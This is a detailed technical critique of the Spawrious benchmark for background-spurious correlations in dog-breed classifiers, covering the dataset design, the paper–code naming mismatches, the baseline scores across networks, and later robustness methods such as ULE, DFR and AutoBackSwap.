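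Unlike composites, the released Spawrious images have no separate layers for the dog and the background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of how classifiers use visual cues, notes this and locates each dog with an object detector, DINO-X. It ignores detections with a confidence below 0.25 and requires the dog's bounding box to cover between 5% and 90% of the image. Showing a network the dog without the background, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with birds, therefore depends on another model's estimate of where the dog is.

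### Counting the images

Spawrious has 152,064 images. Lynch and colleagues explain this total as 2 types of correlation × 4 environments × 6 difficulties × 3,168 images. The product is correct, but the factors do not match the design, which has three difficulty levels for each type of correlation and two training environments. Judging by their code, the dataset appears to consist of two sets, each with 3,168 images for each of the 24 combinations of four breeds and six locations. According to a note in the code, the many-to-many versions use only half of the dataset.

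The number 3,168 equals 72 × 44, so if they used all the prompts equally, each prompt produced 44 images per group and set.

Each version of the benchmark uses 25,344 training images, divided equally among the breeds. Rebalancing the classes, which makes some older benchmarks much easier, therefore has no effect here.

### One-to-one correlation

In a one-to-one correlation, each class has its own context. Let S be the background of an image and Y its breed. The expression 𝟙[S = s] equals 1 if the background is s and 0 otherwise, and 𝟙[Y = c] does the same for the breed. Lynch and colleagues require that, for some pairs of background and breed,

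$$\operatorname{corr}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathbb{1}[S=s_i],\,\mathbb{1}[Y=c_j]\big) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(\mathbb{1}[S=s_i],\,\mathbb{1}[Y=c_j]\big) < 0.$$

In plain terms, the breed and the background occur together more often than chance in training and less often than chance in the test.

In the dataset, each breed appears on two backgrounds in training. One is its own paired background, and the other is a generic background that all four breeds share. The two training environments contain different images and differ in correlation strength, which is 97% in environment 1 and 87% in environment 2. These are the pairings in O2O-Hard, the hardest one-to-one version:

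| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 97% jungle, 3% beach | 87% jungle, 13% beach | 100% mountain |
| Dachshund | 97% mountain, 3% beach | 87% mountain, 13% beach | 100% snow |
| Labrador | 97% snow, 3% beach | 87% snow, 13% beach | 100% desert |
| Corgi | 97% desert, 3% beach | 87% desert, 13% beach | 100% jungle |

In the released code, environment 1 has 3,072 images of each breed on its paired background and 96 on the beach. Environment 2 has 2,756 on the paired background and 412 on the beach. Across both environments, each breed has 508 beach images, or 8% of its total.

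The correlation in the formula between bulldogs and jungle is 0.98 in environment 1, 0.91 in environment 2, and −0.33 at test. The test value does not reach −1 because most of the other dogs, like all the bulldogs, are outside the jungle.

The definition is loose because any positive correlation in training satisfies it, however weak, and the correlation needs to hold for only some of the pairs. The formula doesn't distinguish a spurious cue from a genuine one, so Lynch and colleagues add in words that the feature must not cause the class or be caused by it. They also write that the probability of the paired background given its breed is 1, which contradicts the 97% and 87%. It is the probability of the breed given its paired background that equals 1, since only bulldogs appear in the jungle during training, and this difference matters for IRM.

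A background-only classifier learns from O2O-Hard that jungle always means bulldog, mountain means dachshund, snow means labrador and desert means corgi. On beach images it can only guess, and is right a quarter of the time. Its accuracy is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 97.75% in environment 1 and 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.25 = 90.25% in environment 2, for an average of 94%.

It scores 0% at test time, labeling the bulldogs on the mountain as dachshunds, the dachshunds in the snow as labradors, the labradors in the desert as corgis and the corgis in the jungle as bulldogs. Random guessing would score 25%.

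### Many-to-many correlation

In a many-to-many correlation, a set of classes shares a set of contexts. Lynch and colleagues split the backgrounds into two sets, A₁ and A₂, and the breeds into two sets, B₁ and B₂. For i = 1 and i = 2 they require

$$\operatorname{corr}_{\text{train}}\big(\mathbb{1}[S\in A_i],\,\mathbb{1}[Y\in B_i]\big) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \operatorname{corr}_{\text{test}}\big(\mathbb{1}[S\in A_i],\,\mathbb{1}[Y\in B_i]\big) = -1.$$

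A correlation of 1 means that the match is perfect. In training, a breed from B₁ always appears on a background from A₁ and a breed from B₂ always on one from A₂. At test the sets swap, again without exceptions. (The original formula ends with a condition on an index j that does not occur in it, apparently a misprint.)

Spawrious uses two breeds and two backgrounds in each set. These are the pairings that Lynch and colleagues list for M2M-Hard:

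| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | beach | snow | 50% desert, 50% mountain |
| Dachshund | beach | snow | 50% desert, 50% mountain |
| Labrador | mountain | desert | 50% beach, 50% snow |
| Corgi | mountain | desert | 50% beach, 50% snow |

In training, a beach or snow background narrows the answer to bulldog or dachshund but does not help to choose between them. A classifier that uses only the background is therefore right on 50% of the training images. At test it scores 0%, because it labels every labrador and corgi as a bulldog or dachshund, and every bulldog and dachshund as a labrador or corgi.

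To do well in training, a network must learn to tell apart the two breeds in each pair. It never needs to tell a bulldog from a labrador by its body, because their training backgrounds differ. It could use the background to identify the pair and the dog's appearance to identify the breed within the pair. This rule classifies every training image correctly but every test image incorrectly.

| Classifier | O2O-Hard, training | O2O-Hard, test | M2M-Hard, training | M2M-Hard, test |
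|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Background only | 94% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Background first, dog where the background leaves doubt | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Dog only, recognized perfectly | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Lynch and colleagues emphasize that many-to-many correlations are not a collection of one-to-one correlations, but their formulas do not separate the two cleanly. In M2M-Hard, the correlation between bulldogs and the beach is 0.33 in training and −0.33 at test, which satisfies the one-to-one definition. In practice, they differ because the background alone never identifies the breed in the many-to-many case, so a network can't ignore the dog. Its high training accuracy may suggest that it has learned all four breeds properly.

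### What a method can learn from the two training environments

Methods such as IRM and CORAL compare training environments to find out which cues are unreliable. Lynch and colleagues intend the change from 97% to 87% in the one-to-one versions as a signal that the correlation is spurious. How useful this signal is depends on what a method compares. In O2O-Hard, some quantities change between the environments and others stay the same:

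| Quantity in O2O-Hard | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bulldogs that are in the jungle | 97% | 87% |
| Share of jungle images that show a bulldog | 100% | 100% |
| Share of beach images that show a bulldog | 25% | 25% |
| Share of all images that show the beach | 3% | 13% |
| Accuracy of a background-only classifier | 97.75% | 90.25% |

In the cow example, greenness failed IRM's criterion because the best way to use it differed between the environments. In both environments of O2O-Hard, a jungle background always means bulldog, and all four breeds are equally likely on a beach. The best way to use the background is therefore the same in both, so the background meets IRM's criterion. The practical version of IRM would not penalize it either, since rescaling the output of a well-fitted background classifier would not lower the error in either environment. As a result,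 IRM cannot use the change in correlation strength that Lynch and colleagues built in.

CORAL has more information to use, because it compares the distribution of features. Between environments 1 and 2, beach images rise from 3% to 13% of the total and each of the other four backgrounds falls from 24.25% to 21.75%. The breeds stay equally common, so CORAL penalizes background features but not breed features. But the penalty is largest for features that separate the beach from the other backgrounds, which don't predict the breed. The harmful features, which separate jungle from snow or desert, differ little between environments.

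GroupDRO with group labels has the most useful information, which lets it treat bulldogs on the beach as a separate group and give them extra weight. The background doesn't help identify the breed in beach images, so the network has to learn what each breed looks like. GroupDRO with only environment labels can at most emphasize environment 2, where the correlation strength is still 87%.

Even in O2O-Hard, a network can rely on the background and still make no training errors in either environment. As the table of classifiers shows, this happens if it uses the dog only when the background is a beach. The beach images make such reliance unlikely but not impossible, because a network that can recognize all four breeds on the beach has learned what it needs for the other backgrounds but may not apply it to them.

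In the many-to-many versions, bulldogs and dachshunds appear only on the beach or in the snow in both training environments, and labradors and corgis never do. This link between class and background is equally strong in both environments, so comparing them cannot show that it is spurious. Group labels don't help either. The training set has eight groups of equal size, and none contains a bulldog in the desert or a labrador on the beach. GroupDRO therefore has no minority group to emphasize, and DFR cannot build the balanced set it needs from the training images.

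The mixed rule and a correct dog classifier have the same labels, the same groups and zero error in each environment, so a method that uses only this information cannot tell them apart. Which one a network learns depends on which is easier to learn and on the network's pretraining. To favor the dog classifier, a method needs other information, such as which pixels belong to the dog or a few images from the missing groups. The many-to-many versions therefore test which rule a network learns by default more than they test methods that compare environments.

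A low score on O2O-Hard can show that a method failed to use available information, whereas a low score on M2M-Hard may only show that the training data did not contain the information needed to solve the task. One could object that this makes M2M-Hard unfair. Lynch and colleagues would answer that data collected in two places, such as the tundra and the savanna, can lack this information too, and that nobody may notice until the classifier fails.

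### How ERM's scores set the difficulty levels

Lynch and colleagues had no theory of which pairings would be hard, so they tried 20 random arrangements of breeds and backgrounds for each type of correlation and assigned difficulty levels according to how badly an ERM classifier did. They did not choose O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard this way, because they had already used those two arrangements in early experiments.

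Twenty is a small sample. If bulldogs always go with dachshunds and labradors with corgis, as in all three many-to-many versions, there are 90 ways to give each pair of breeds two of the six backgrounds, so arrangements harder than M2M-Hard may well exist.

The difficulty labels also do not correspond to any measured property of the images. All three many-to-many versions perfectly correlate pairs of breeds with pairs of backgrounds, and all three one-to-one versions use correlations of 97% and 87%. The difference in difficulty has to come from the particular backgrounds, perhaps because some are easier for a network to recognize or because the dogs look different in them.

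The O2O-Medium test also puts corgis in snow, which is not in the training set, while the other three breeds appear on backgrounds that belonged to a different breed in training. A classifier that uses only the background gets those three breeds wrong, but it has no rule for snow and might label some corgis correctly by luck. In O2O-Easy and O2O-Hard, all four test backgrounds point to a wrong breed. In this respect O2O-Medium is the mildest of the three, although its name suggests medium difficulty.

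"Hard" therefore means hard for ERM with one particular network. The difficulty ranking may differ for other networks, and when Lynch and colleagues trained a larger network with ERM, it did worse on M2M-Medium than on M2M-Hard. Choosing arrangements by ERM's score may also make ERM look weaker in comparisons, because an arrangement that is unusually hard for ERM may not be unusually hard for other methods.

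### Where the paper and the code disagree

The one-to-one versions in the released code match the paper, including the 97% and 87% proportions. Roder and Schweighofer describe the split between paired and shared backgrounds as 9:1, which is rounded from the 92% and 8% obtained by pooling the two environments.

The many-to-many versions have the same names in both places, but the names refer to different arrangements. Roder and Schweighofer noticed this and followed the code.

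| Training backgrounds for bulldog and dachshund | Training backgrounds for labrador and corgi | Name in the paper | Name in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirt, jungle | snow, beach | M2M-Easy | m2m_hard |
| desert, mountain | dirt, jungle | M2M-Medium | m2m_easy |
| beach, snow | mountain, desert | M2M-Hard | m2m_medium |

The version that loads as "m2m_hard" is the one Lynch and colleagues call Easy in the paper, and their example script loads it by default.

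The CLIP results support reading Roder and Schweighofer's "m2m-hard" as the paper's M2M-Easy. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 79.6% on both O2O-Easy and O2O-Hard and 79.9% on "m2m-hard", which suggests that the same group was the weakest each time. Dachshunds in the snow and corgis in the jungle are in the test sets of O2O-Easy, O2O-Hard and the paper's M2M-Easy, but not in the test set of the paper's M2M-Hard.

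The paper and the code also divide the many-to-many training images between the two environments differently. In the paper's list of pairings for M2M-Hard, bulldogs and dachshunds are both on the beach in environment 1 and both in the snow in environment 2. In the code, bulldogs are on the beach and dachshunds in the snow in environment 1, and they trade places in environment 2. The paper's text matches neither. In the text, M2M-Medium has two backgrounds per environment, and M2M-Easy and M2M-Hard have four. In the list of pairings, M2M-Hard has two, and M2M-Easy and M2M-Medium have four.

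The arrangement doesn't affect ERM, which pools the environments and so trains on the same images either way. It matters somewhat for methods that compare environments. In the code's version, a background-only classifier fitted to environment 1 would score 100% there and 0% in environment 2, so a method could learn that a single background is an unreliable guide to the breed, but the link between the two pairs would remain.

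With the listed pairings, environment 1 contains only beach and mountain scenes and environment 2 only snow and desert scenes. CORAL's penalty would encourage the network to treat beach like snow and mountain like desert. If that were its only effect, the network would keep the distinction that fails at test. Lynch and colleagues write that mixing the two arrangements made little difference in their early experiments.

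The code can also cause smaller differences between studies. When it needs only part of a folder, such as 96 of the beach images, it takes the first files the operating system lists. Python does not guarantee the order of that list, so two laboratories may train on different beach images. The package also has no separate validation set. The instructions suggest setting aside a random 20% of the training images, but these have the same correlation as the rest, so they cannot reveal whether a model relies on the background. The licence is unclear because the repository gives CC0 in the licence file, CC BY 4.0 in the introduction and CC BY-SA 4.0 in the installation script.

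The naming problem has the largest effect on published results. *Inference Dynamics* reports experiments on "M2M-Hard" with the official data splits. If its researchers loaded the data by that name, they tested what the Spawrious paper calls M2M-Easy. The scores that Lynch and colleagues published for M2M-Hard correspond to Roder and Schweighofer's results for "m2m-medium".

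## The first experiments on Spawrious

In 2023, Lynch and colleagues trained classifiers with six methods on each version of Spawrious and tested them on new pairings of breed and background. Later methods and networks have scored higher, but recent papers still copy the 2023 scores as baselines. The usefulness of these baselines depends on the networks, the tuning and how the pairings were chosen.

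### Methods, tuning and test sets

The six methods are ERM, GroupDRO, IRM, CORAL, CausIRL and MMD-AAE. Lynch and colleagues used the DomainBed implementations, so their GroupDRO raises the weight of whole training environments rather than groups. Its scores therefore do not show how well GroupDRO performs with group labels.

CausIRL and MMD-AAE share CORAL's aim of making the network's features look the same in every training environment. CausIRL builds two mixtures of features from different environments and penalizes a single distance between the mixtures. If the features carry no trace of the environment, the two mixtures have the same distribution and the penalty is zero. MMD-AAE penalizes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between environments:

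$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here x and x′ are the features of two images from one environment, y and y′ are those of two images from the other, and k is a function that is large when its two inputs are similar. The MMD is zero when images resemble each other as much across the environments as within them. MMD-AAE also has an adversarial autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs the features while a second network, trained against it, pushes the compressed features toward a fixed distribution.

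Lynch and colleagues started from ResNets with 18 and 50 layers, pretrained on ImageNet. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay for ERM in 20 random trials, and ran ten more trials for each of the other methods to tune its own settings, such as the strength of its penalty. They tuned only on O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard, and reused the settings on the other versions of the same type.

They chose among settings by accuracy on held-out training images. All methods scored 98% to 99% on images with the training mixture, so this criterion could hardly distinguish a network that relied on the background from one that did not. It may even have favored weak penalties, because strong ones can slightly reduce accuracy on familiar images.

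Every test image shows a pairing that is missing from the training set. The published score is the average accuracy on these images.

### The ResNet50 scores

| Version | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM | CORAL | CausIRL | MMD-AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2O-Easy | 77.49% | 80.58% | 75.45% | 89.66% | 89.32% | 78.81% |
| O2O-Medium | 76.60% | 75.96% | 76.39% | 81.05% | 78.64% | 75.33% |
| O2O-Hard | 71.32% | 76.99% | 74.90% | 79.65% | 80.40% | 72.66% |
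| M2M-Easy | 83.80% | 79.96% | 76.15% | 81.26% | 85.76% | 80.55% |
| M2M-Medium | 53.05% | 61.01% | 67.82% | 65.18% | 63.15% | 59.43% |
| M2M-Hard | 58.70% | 60.86% | 60.93% | 67.97% | 68.93% | 54.39% |
| Average | 70.16% | 72.56% | 71.94% | 77.46% | 77.20% | 70.20% |

CORAL has the highest published average, 7.3 points above ERM, but the published average for CausIRL is wrong. CausIRL's six scores actually average 77.70%, a quarter of a point above CORAL's average, which is too small a difference to be meaningful here.

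No method passed 70% on M2M-Medium or M2M-Hard. Lynch and colleagues say that methods stay below 70% on the hard versions in general, but every ResNet50 scored between 71% and 81% on O2O-Hard. Many-to-many correlations are not always harder than one-to-one ones, since ERM got its best score on M2M-Easy.

The original table gives a spread beside each score, such as 0.09 beside ERM's 71.32% on O2O-Hard. These spreads are probably fractions, with 0.09 meaning nine percentage points, because the scores of separately trained networks rarely fall within a tenth of a point of each other. If so, many of the differences between methods on the same version could be noise. For example, GroupDRO leads ERM by less than six points on O2O-Hard.

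Lynch and colleagues intended the change in correlation strength from 97% to 87% to give methods such as IRM a signal, but IRM gained little from it. On the one-to-one versions, IRM averaged 75.6% and ERM 75.1%.

CORAL's results are harder to explain. It beat ERM by an average of 8.3 points on the one-to-one versions and 6.3 points on the many-to-many versions. In the many-to-many versions, the harmful link is equally strong in both environments, so comparing the environments cannot reveal it. The penalty may weaken background features in general and leave the network less able to tell the two sets of backgrounds apart. Or it may act as extra regularization, in which case CORAL's success would be weak evidence about learning from several environments.

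### How the ranking changes with the network

The ResNet18 scores are lower, and the order of the methods is different.

| Version | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM | CORAL | CausIRL | MMD-AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O2O-Easy | 72.15% | 68.72% | 71.26% | 83.85% | 84.21% | 82.92% |
| O2O-Medium | 69.85% | 71.87% | 68.18% | 73.96% | 73.45% | 74.09% |
| O2O-Hard | 65.65% | 60.90% | 63.78% | 72.18% | 71.20% | 72.60% |
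| M2M-Easy | 72.51% | 74.82% | 73.28% | 79.91% | 81.21% | 83.45% |
| M2M-Medium | 51.36% | 52.06% | 42.43% | 58.09% | 56.79% | 60.27% |
| M2M-Hard | 47.02% | 52.79% | 44.51% | 56.51% | 56.31% | 58.26% |
| Average | 63.09% | 63.53% | 60.57% | 70.75% | 70.52% | 71.93% |

IRM came last on ResNet18, 11.4 points behind MMD-AAE. Lynch and colleagues took this as support for earlier warnings about IRM. But on ResNet50, IRM gained 11.4 points and overtook ERM, while MMD-AAE lost 1.7 points and fell from first to fifth. Testing only on ResNet18 would have favored MMD-AAE, even though it was level with ordinary training on ResNet50.

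Tuning may be part of the reason. Lynch and colleagues published separate settings for the two networks, and with ten random trials per method, chance could also have affected the results. CORAL and CausIRL did well on both networks, and only they showed a consistent advantage over ERM in this experiment.

Replacing ResNet18 with ResNet50 raised ERM's average by 7.1 points, almost as much as CORAL's lead over ERM on the larger network. Size alone does not explain this gain. Lynch and colleagues also tried ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes how the patches relate to one another. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-22k, which is larger than the usual ImageNet. It averaged 59.44% with ERM and 60.36% with MMD-AAE, below both ResNets. Its four scores on M2M-Medium and M2M-Hard were all between 42% and 47%.

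They concluded that vision transformers are not more robust to spurious correlations than convolutional networks such as ResNets. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only one transformer and two methods, and later experiments with other pretrained transformers suggest otherwise.

### Which mistakes the networks made

A network that relies on the background should make the same mistakes as a background-only classifier. On the O2O-Hard test, that classifier labels bulldogs as dachshunds, dachshunds as labradors, labradors as corgis and corgis as bulldogs.

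Lynch and colleagues looked for these mistakes in their ERM networks. They show a bulldog on a mountain that a network labelled a dachshund. They also give confusion matrices, which count how often the network predicted each breed for each true breed. In the O2O-Hard matrix, the most common mistake was labelling a dachshund as a labrador. Both examples fit the background explanation. The training set had equal numbers of each breed, so the mistakes were not just the result of some breeds being more common in training.

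The most common mistake is fairly weak evidence that the background matters. Four of the twelve possible mistakes follow the background, so one of those four would be the most common about a third of the time even if the background played no role. Dachshunds might also resemble labradors in these pictures. Comparing each predicted mistake in the matrix with its reverse is a better test. Resemblance would tend to cause mistakes in both directions, while the background predicts dachshunds labelled as labradors but not the reverse. The same is true of the other three predicted mistakes. If the predicted mistakes are much more common than their reverses, resemblance is a poor explanation.

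The example from M2M-Hard has a different problem. It shows a bulldog in the snow that the network labelled a labrador, and the paper explains the error by saying that labradors appeared in snow during training. But the paper's list of pairings for M2M-Hard puts bulldogs in snow during training, and labradors on mountains and in deserts. The example fits the arrangement that the list calls M2M-Easy and the released code calls "m2m_hard".

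The published M2M-Hard scores may therefore belong to the code's "m2m_hard" rather than to the arrangement in the list. Later results give this some support. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports worst-group accuracies for ERM with ResNet18 of 73.8% on M2M-Easy, 58.9% on M2M-Medium and 54.9% on M2M-Hard, the same order as in the 2023 experiment. If the 2024 researchers loaded the images by name from the released code, the two sets of scores probably use the same names for the same arrangements. Anyone who used the list of pairings to match the 2023 scores to later ones would then be comparing different tasks.

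### What the scores say about context

ERM's lowest score on either ResNet was 47.02%, on M2M-Hard with ResNet18. A classifier that always followed the background when it conflicted with the dog would score 0% there. ResNet18 identified the breed correctly in nearly half of the images whose background was associated with a different breed, so these networks used both the dog and the background.

Accuracy fell from about 98% on familiar pairings of class and background to 47% on new ones. The change in background may explain only part of this drop, because the dogs in the test images may also look different from those in training. Testing images of the same dog against two backgrounds would show how much the background contributes.

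A more direct estimate comes from heat maps that show how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) calculates the share that comes from context. After ordinary training, this share was 44.8% on Spawrious and 46.1% on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images in training. GALS, which uses a vision-language model to guide the network's attention to the object, reduced the Spawrious share to 28.1%. The similar shares after ordinary training suggest that networks rely on generated backgrounds about as much as on pasted ones. But heat maps are only estimates, and a large background share does not mean that the background changed the answer.

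Average accuracy is less misleading on Spawrious than on Waterbirds, because every test image breaks the training correlation, so there is no easy majority to raise the average. But it can still hide a large difference between breeds. On O2O-Medium, a ResNet50 trained with ULE, a method described below, had an average accuracy of 75.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 54.5%. That test has one group per breed, so the other three breeds averaged about 82%.

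In 2024 the designers of ULE knew of no earlier worst-group results for Spawrious, but more recent papers report them. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports worst-group and average accuracy on all six versions. *Inference Dynamics* pairs worst-group accuracy with accuracy on images where the background agrees with the class, to check that a correction does not cause errors on images the classifier already gets right.

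### Did the choice of pairings put ERM at a disadvantage?

Lynch and colleagues chose four of the six arrangements based on ERM's scores, which could make ERM look weaker relative to the other methods than it is.

The ResNet50 results show some signs of this. ERM came last of the six methods on M2M-Medium and O2O-Hard, which counted as difficult because ERM had scored low on them. It came second on M2M-Easy, which counted as easy because ERM had scored high on it. The pattern disappears on ResNet18, where ERM came last on M2M-Easy but fourth on O2O-Hard.

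With ResNet50, ERM trailed the mean of the other five methods by an average of 4.6 points on O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard, the two arrangements that the researchers did not choose this way, and by 3.4 points on the four that they did. The smaller gap on the chosen four doesn't show that the selection did no harm, because the researchers tuned the methods only on O2O-Easy and M2M-Hard. Selecting by ERM's score should widen the gap on the other four versions, but reusing the tuned settings there should narrow it, because a penalty strength that suits one arrangement may not suit another. CORAL's lead over ERM averaged 10.7 points on the two tuned versions and 5.6 on the rest.

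The two effects could cancel, and this design cannot separate them. Averaging over random arrangements, with fresh tuning for each, would have avoided both problems but required much more computing. The rankings from the 2023 experiment are therefore less reliable than its main finding, that all the methods lost a lot of accuracy on new pairings. That finding does not depend on how ERM compares with the other methods.

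### Later methods on the same networks

*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* also lists ResNet50 scores for six further methods, credited to Lynch and colleagues. One of these methods, JTT, scored 87.4% on O2O-Hard, seven points above the best of the original six methods, but only 57.6% on M2M-Hard, slightly below ERM. The one-to-one training sets contain some images on a background that all four breeds share. A network that relies on the background gets many of these wrong, so JTT can find them and give them extra weight. The many-to-many training sets contain no images that break the correlation, so JTT has no such images to upweight.

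Mixup-RS did the reverse. It is a form of Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Mixup-RS scored 75.8% on O2O-Hard but 71.2% on M2M-Hard, where none of the original six methods had reached 70%.

ULE itself trains two networks in parallel on the same images. The first, which its designers call the student, learns the task with the ordinary classification loss and tends to pick up the shortcut. The second, the teacher, minimizes

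$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + (1-\lambda)\,\big\|\mathcal{N}(-g_s)-\mathcal{N}(g_t)\big\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, g_s and g_t measure how strongly each network's output responds to each feature, and 𝒩 divides them by their largest absolute value. The penalty is lowest when the teacher's responses are the opposite of the student's, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. ULE needs no group or environment labels, but it assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the real task. This assumption provides a basis for favoring the dog over the background in the many-to-many versions, where the labels provide none. If the dog were easier to learn than the background, the penalty would push the teacher toward the background.

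With ResNet50, ULE scored 82.4% on M2M-Medium and 80.4% on M2M-Hard, more than 20 points above the 2023 ERM scores. On O2O-Hard it scored 76.8%, well below JTT. Not all of the gain over ERM comes from the method, because the ULE experiments used newer pretrained weights and settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, and trained only the last layer. In a closer comparison with ERM on ResNet18, ULE raised average worst-group accuracy from 50.5% to 65.7% on the one-to-one versions and from 62.5% to 69.8% on the many-to-many versions.

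That ERM baseline does much better on M2M-Hard than the 2023 one. Its worst-group accuracy of 54.9% is higher than the 47.0% average accuracy that Lynch and colleagues reported for the same network.

Baseline scores can also change when one paper copies them from another. The ULE paper lists CausIRL at 71.4% and MMD-AAE at 66.9% on M2M-Hard, whereas the Spawrious paper gives 68.9% and 54.4%. Both papers report the same averages for these methods, and those averages do not match the ULE paper's M2M-Hard scores. The ULE paper's figures may come from another version of the Spawrious paper.

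### Pretraining makes a larger difference

The largest differences in later work come from how the network was pretrained. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) compares networks pretrained on unlabeled images, using the O2O-Hard pairings. A classifier built on DINOv2 scored 81% and one built on MoCo-v3 scored 37%, a gap of 44 points. The six methods of 2023, all using the same ResNet50, differed by at most nine points on O2O-Hard.

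The researchers then compressed the training set into a few synthetic images, optimized so that training on them has a similar effect to training on the full set. The images made with DINOv2 show recognizable dogs of the right breeds, while in those made with MoCo-v3 only the backgrounds are clear. This supports the view that MoCo-v3's classifier had learned the backgrounds, although an image optimized for a network does not show everything the network uses.

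*$A^2$* (2026) reports results for DINOv2 vision transformers of several sizes. Its method uses small square crops of the image and builds on the finding that smaller transformers of this kind locate objects better than larger ones. The table lists accuracy on the new pairings.

| Network and method | O2O-Hard | M2M-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Small (21 million parameters), random crops | 38.2% | 22.1% |
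| Small, center crop | 80.2% | 68.4% |
| Giant (1.1 billion parameters), center crop | 72.6% | 61.4% |
| Small, DFR | 86.1% | 73.4% |
| Giant, DFR | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| Small, DFR with A² crops | 95.2% | 86.2% |

With a center crop and no robustness method, the small transformer matched the best 2023 scores on both versions, although it has fewer parameters than a ResNet50. The poor ViT-B/16 results of 2023 therefore reflect that network's pretraining more than its architecture. Random crops did far worse, probably because they often miss the dog. A center crop usually includes the dog because the Spawrious prompts specify a close-up. For the same reason, Spawrious does not test whether a classifier can find a small object away from the middle of the picture.

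The giant network did worse than the small one with a center crop but better with DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced groups. This is likely because its features describe the dogs very well, but ordinary training of the last layer gives too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same on Waterbirds.

DFR's scores on M2M-Hard may not be comparable with those of ERM and CORAL, because DFR needs a balanced set that the many-to-many training images cannot supply. If that set contained the class-background pairings missing from training, DFR used data that ERM and CORAL did not, and its 88.0% does not show that the original task is nearly solved.

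ULE also did much better on a large transformer. Its average worst-group accuracy with ViT-H-14 was 88.5% on the one-to-one versions and 91.2% on the many-to-many versions, up from 69.3% and 79.1% with ResNet50. These worst-group figures are stricter than the 2023 averages, and they leave much less room for improvement than the original results suggested.

Some reported Spawrious scores come from a modified task. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) uses only the first training environment of O2O-Easy and raises the correlation strength from 97% to 100%. This removes the beach images, the only ones whose background does not reveal the breed, so methods such as JTT and GroupDRO with group labels have no minority images to use. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) handles the dog and the background separately, and finds the dog by giving an object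 detector the prompt "dog". No 2023 method was given the dog's location, so its score is not directly comparable with theirs.

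## The 2026 retest of Spawrious and the Spurious Vehicles dataset

Most Spawrious scores published after 2023 come from different laboratories that started from different pretrained networks and tuned them differently. In June 2026, Roder and Schweighofer compared seven baselines with their own method, AutoBackSwap, under one procedure. They trained all eight on the six versions of Spawrious, on Waterbirds, and on a new generated dataset called Spurious Vehicles. They also trained on Waterbirds with the minority images removed. Removing those images affected the results more than the choice among most of the methods did.

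### How AutoBackSwap works

AutoBackSwap cuts objects out of the training images and pastes them onto other training backgrounds, so the background no longer predicts the class. It has to know roughly where each object is, which it learns from a few hundred labelled examples.

An annotator lays a 16 × 16 grid over an image and marks the cells that contain part of the object. On Waterbirds, one person marked 287 images in a little over four hours. For the two generated datasets, Roder and Schweighofer simulated the annotator. They ran SAM3 on the training images and reduced its masks for 400 of them to the same grid. A small network, EfficientNet-B0, then learns to estimate how likely each cell is to contain the object and makes these estimates for the whole training set.

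The program cuts each image using two thresholds. For the object, it keeps only the cells where the detector is confident, so the cutout includes little of the old background. For the background, it removes every cell that might contain part of the object, because a leftover piece could lead AOT-GAN, the network that fills the hole, to redraw the animal. During training, the program rotates, rescales and shifts a cutout, then pastes it onto a filled-in background from another image. The composite keeps the object's label.

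To choose a background, the program picks a class at random, with equal probability, and then takes the background of a random image from that class. An object of class y therefore lands on a background of type s with probability

$$P(S=s \mid Y=y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{y'} P_{\text{train}}(S=s \mid Y=y')$$

where |𝒴| is the number of classes. The right-hand side does not depend on y, so the background carries no information about the class. In the many-to-many versions of Spawrious, every breed appears on each of the four training backgrounds a quarter of the time. Half of these composites show pairings that the original training images lack and that the test contains. AutoBackSwap thus makes its own rough versions of the missing groups out of the training images.

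The choice of which cells to cut out affected accuracy more than the choice of fill. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped sharply when the annotations marked only the cells entirely inside the bird, but marking every cell that touched the bird did little harm. Grids of 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 cells were too coarse. Replacing AOT-GAN with simpler fills, such as the average color of the remaining background, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two points.

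AutoBackSwap needs the detector only for training, and the finished classifier receives whole images. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* describes an alternative that crops every image to the object, including at test time. In the paper's experiments on Spawrious, this simple baseline outperformed published methods that change the training procedure, but it needs a detector to find the object in each new image. The paper also argues against treating every link between object and background as spurious, since some classes are hard to recognize without their surroundings. This objection applies to AutoBackSwap too, because a classifier trained on shuffled backgrounds cannot learn to use the helpful ones.

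### The methods in the comparison

Four of the baselines, ERM, DFR, GroupDRO and CORAL, also appeared in earlier experiments. Unlike the versions that Lynch and colleagues tested in 2023, GroupDRO here uses group labels instead of environment labels, and CORAL matches features across backgrounds instead of across environments.

The fifth baseline is ERM with heavy augmentation, which adds random color changes, Mixup and CutMix. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and divides the label between their classes. The sixth, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), retrains the last layer as DFR does, but without group labels. It gives more weight to images that the first network classified poorly.

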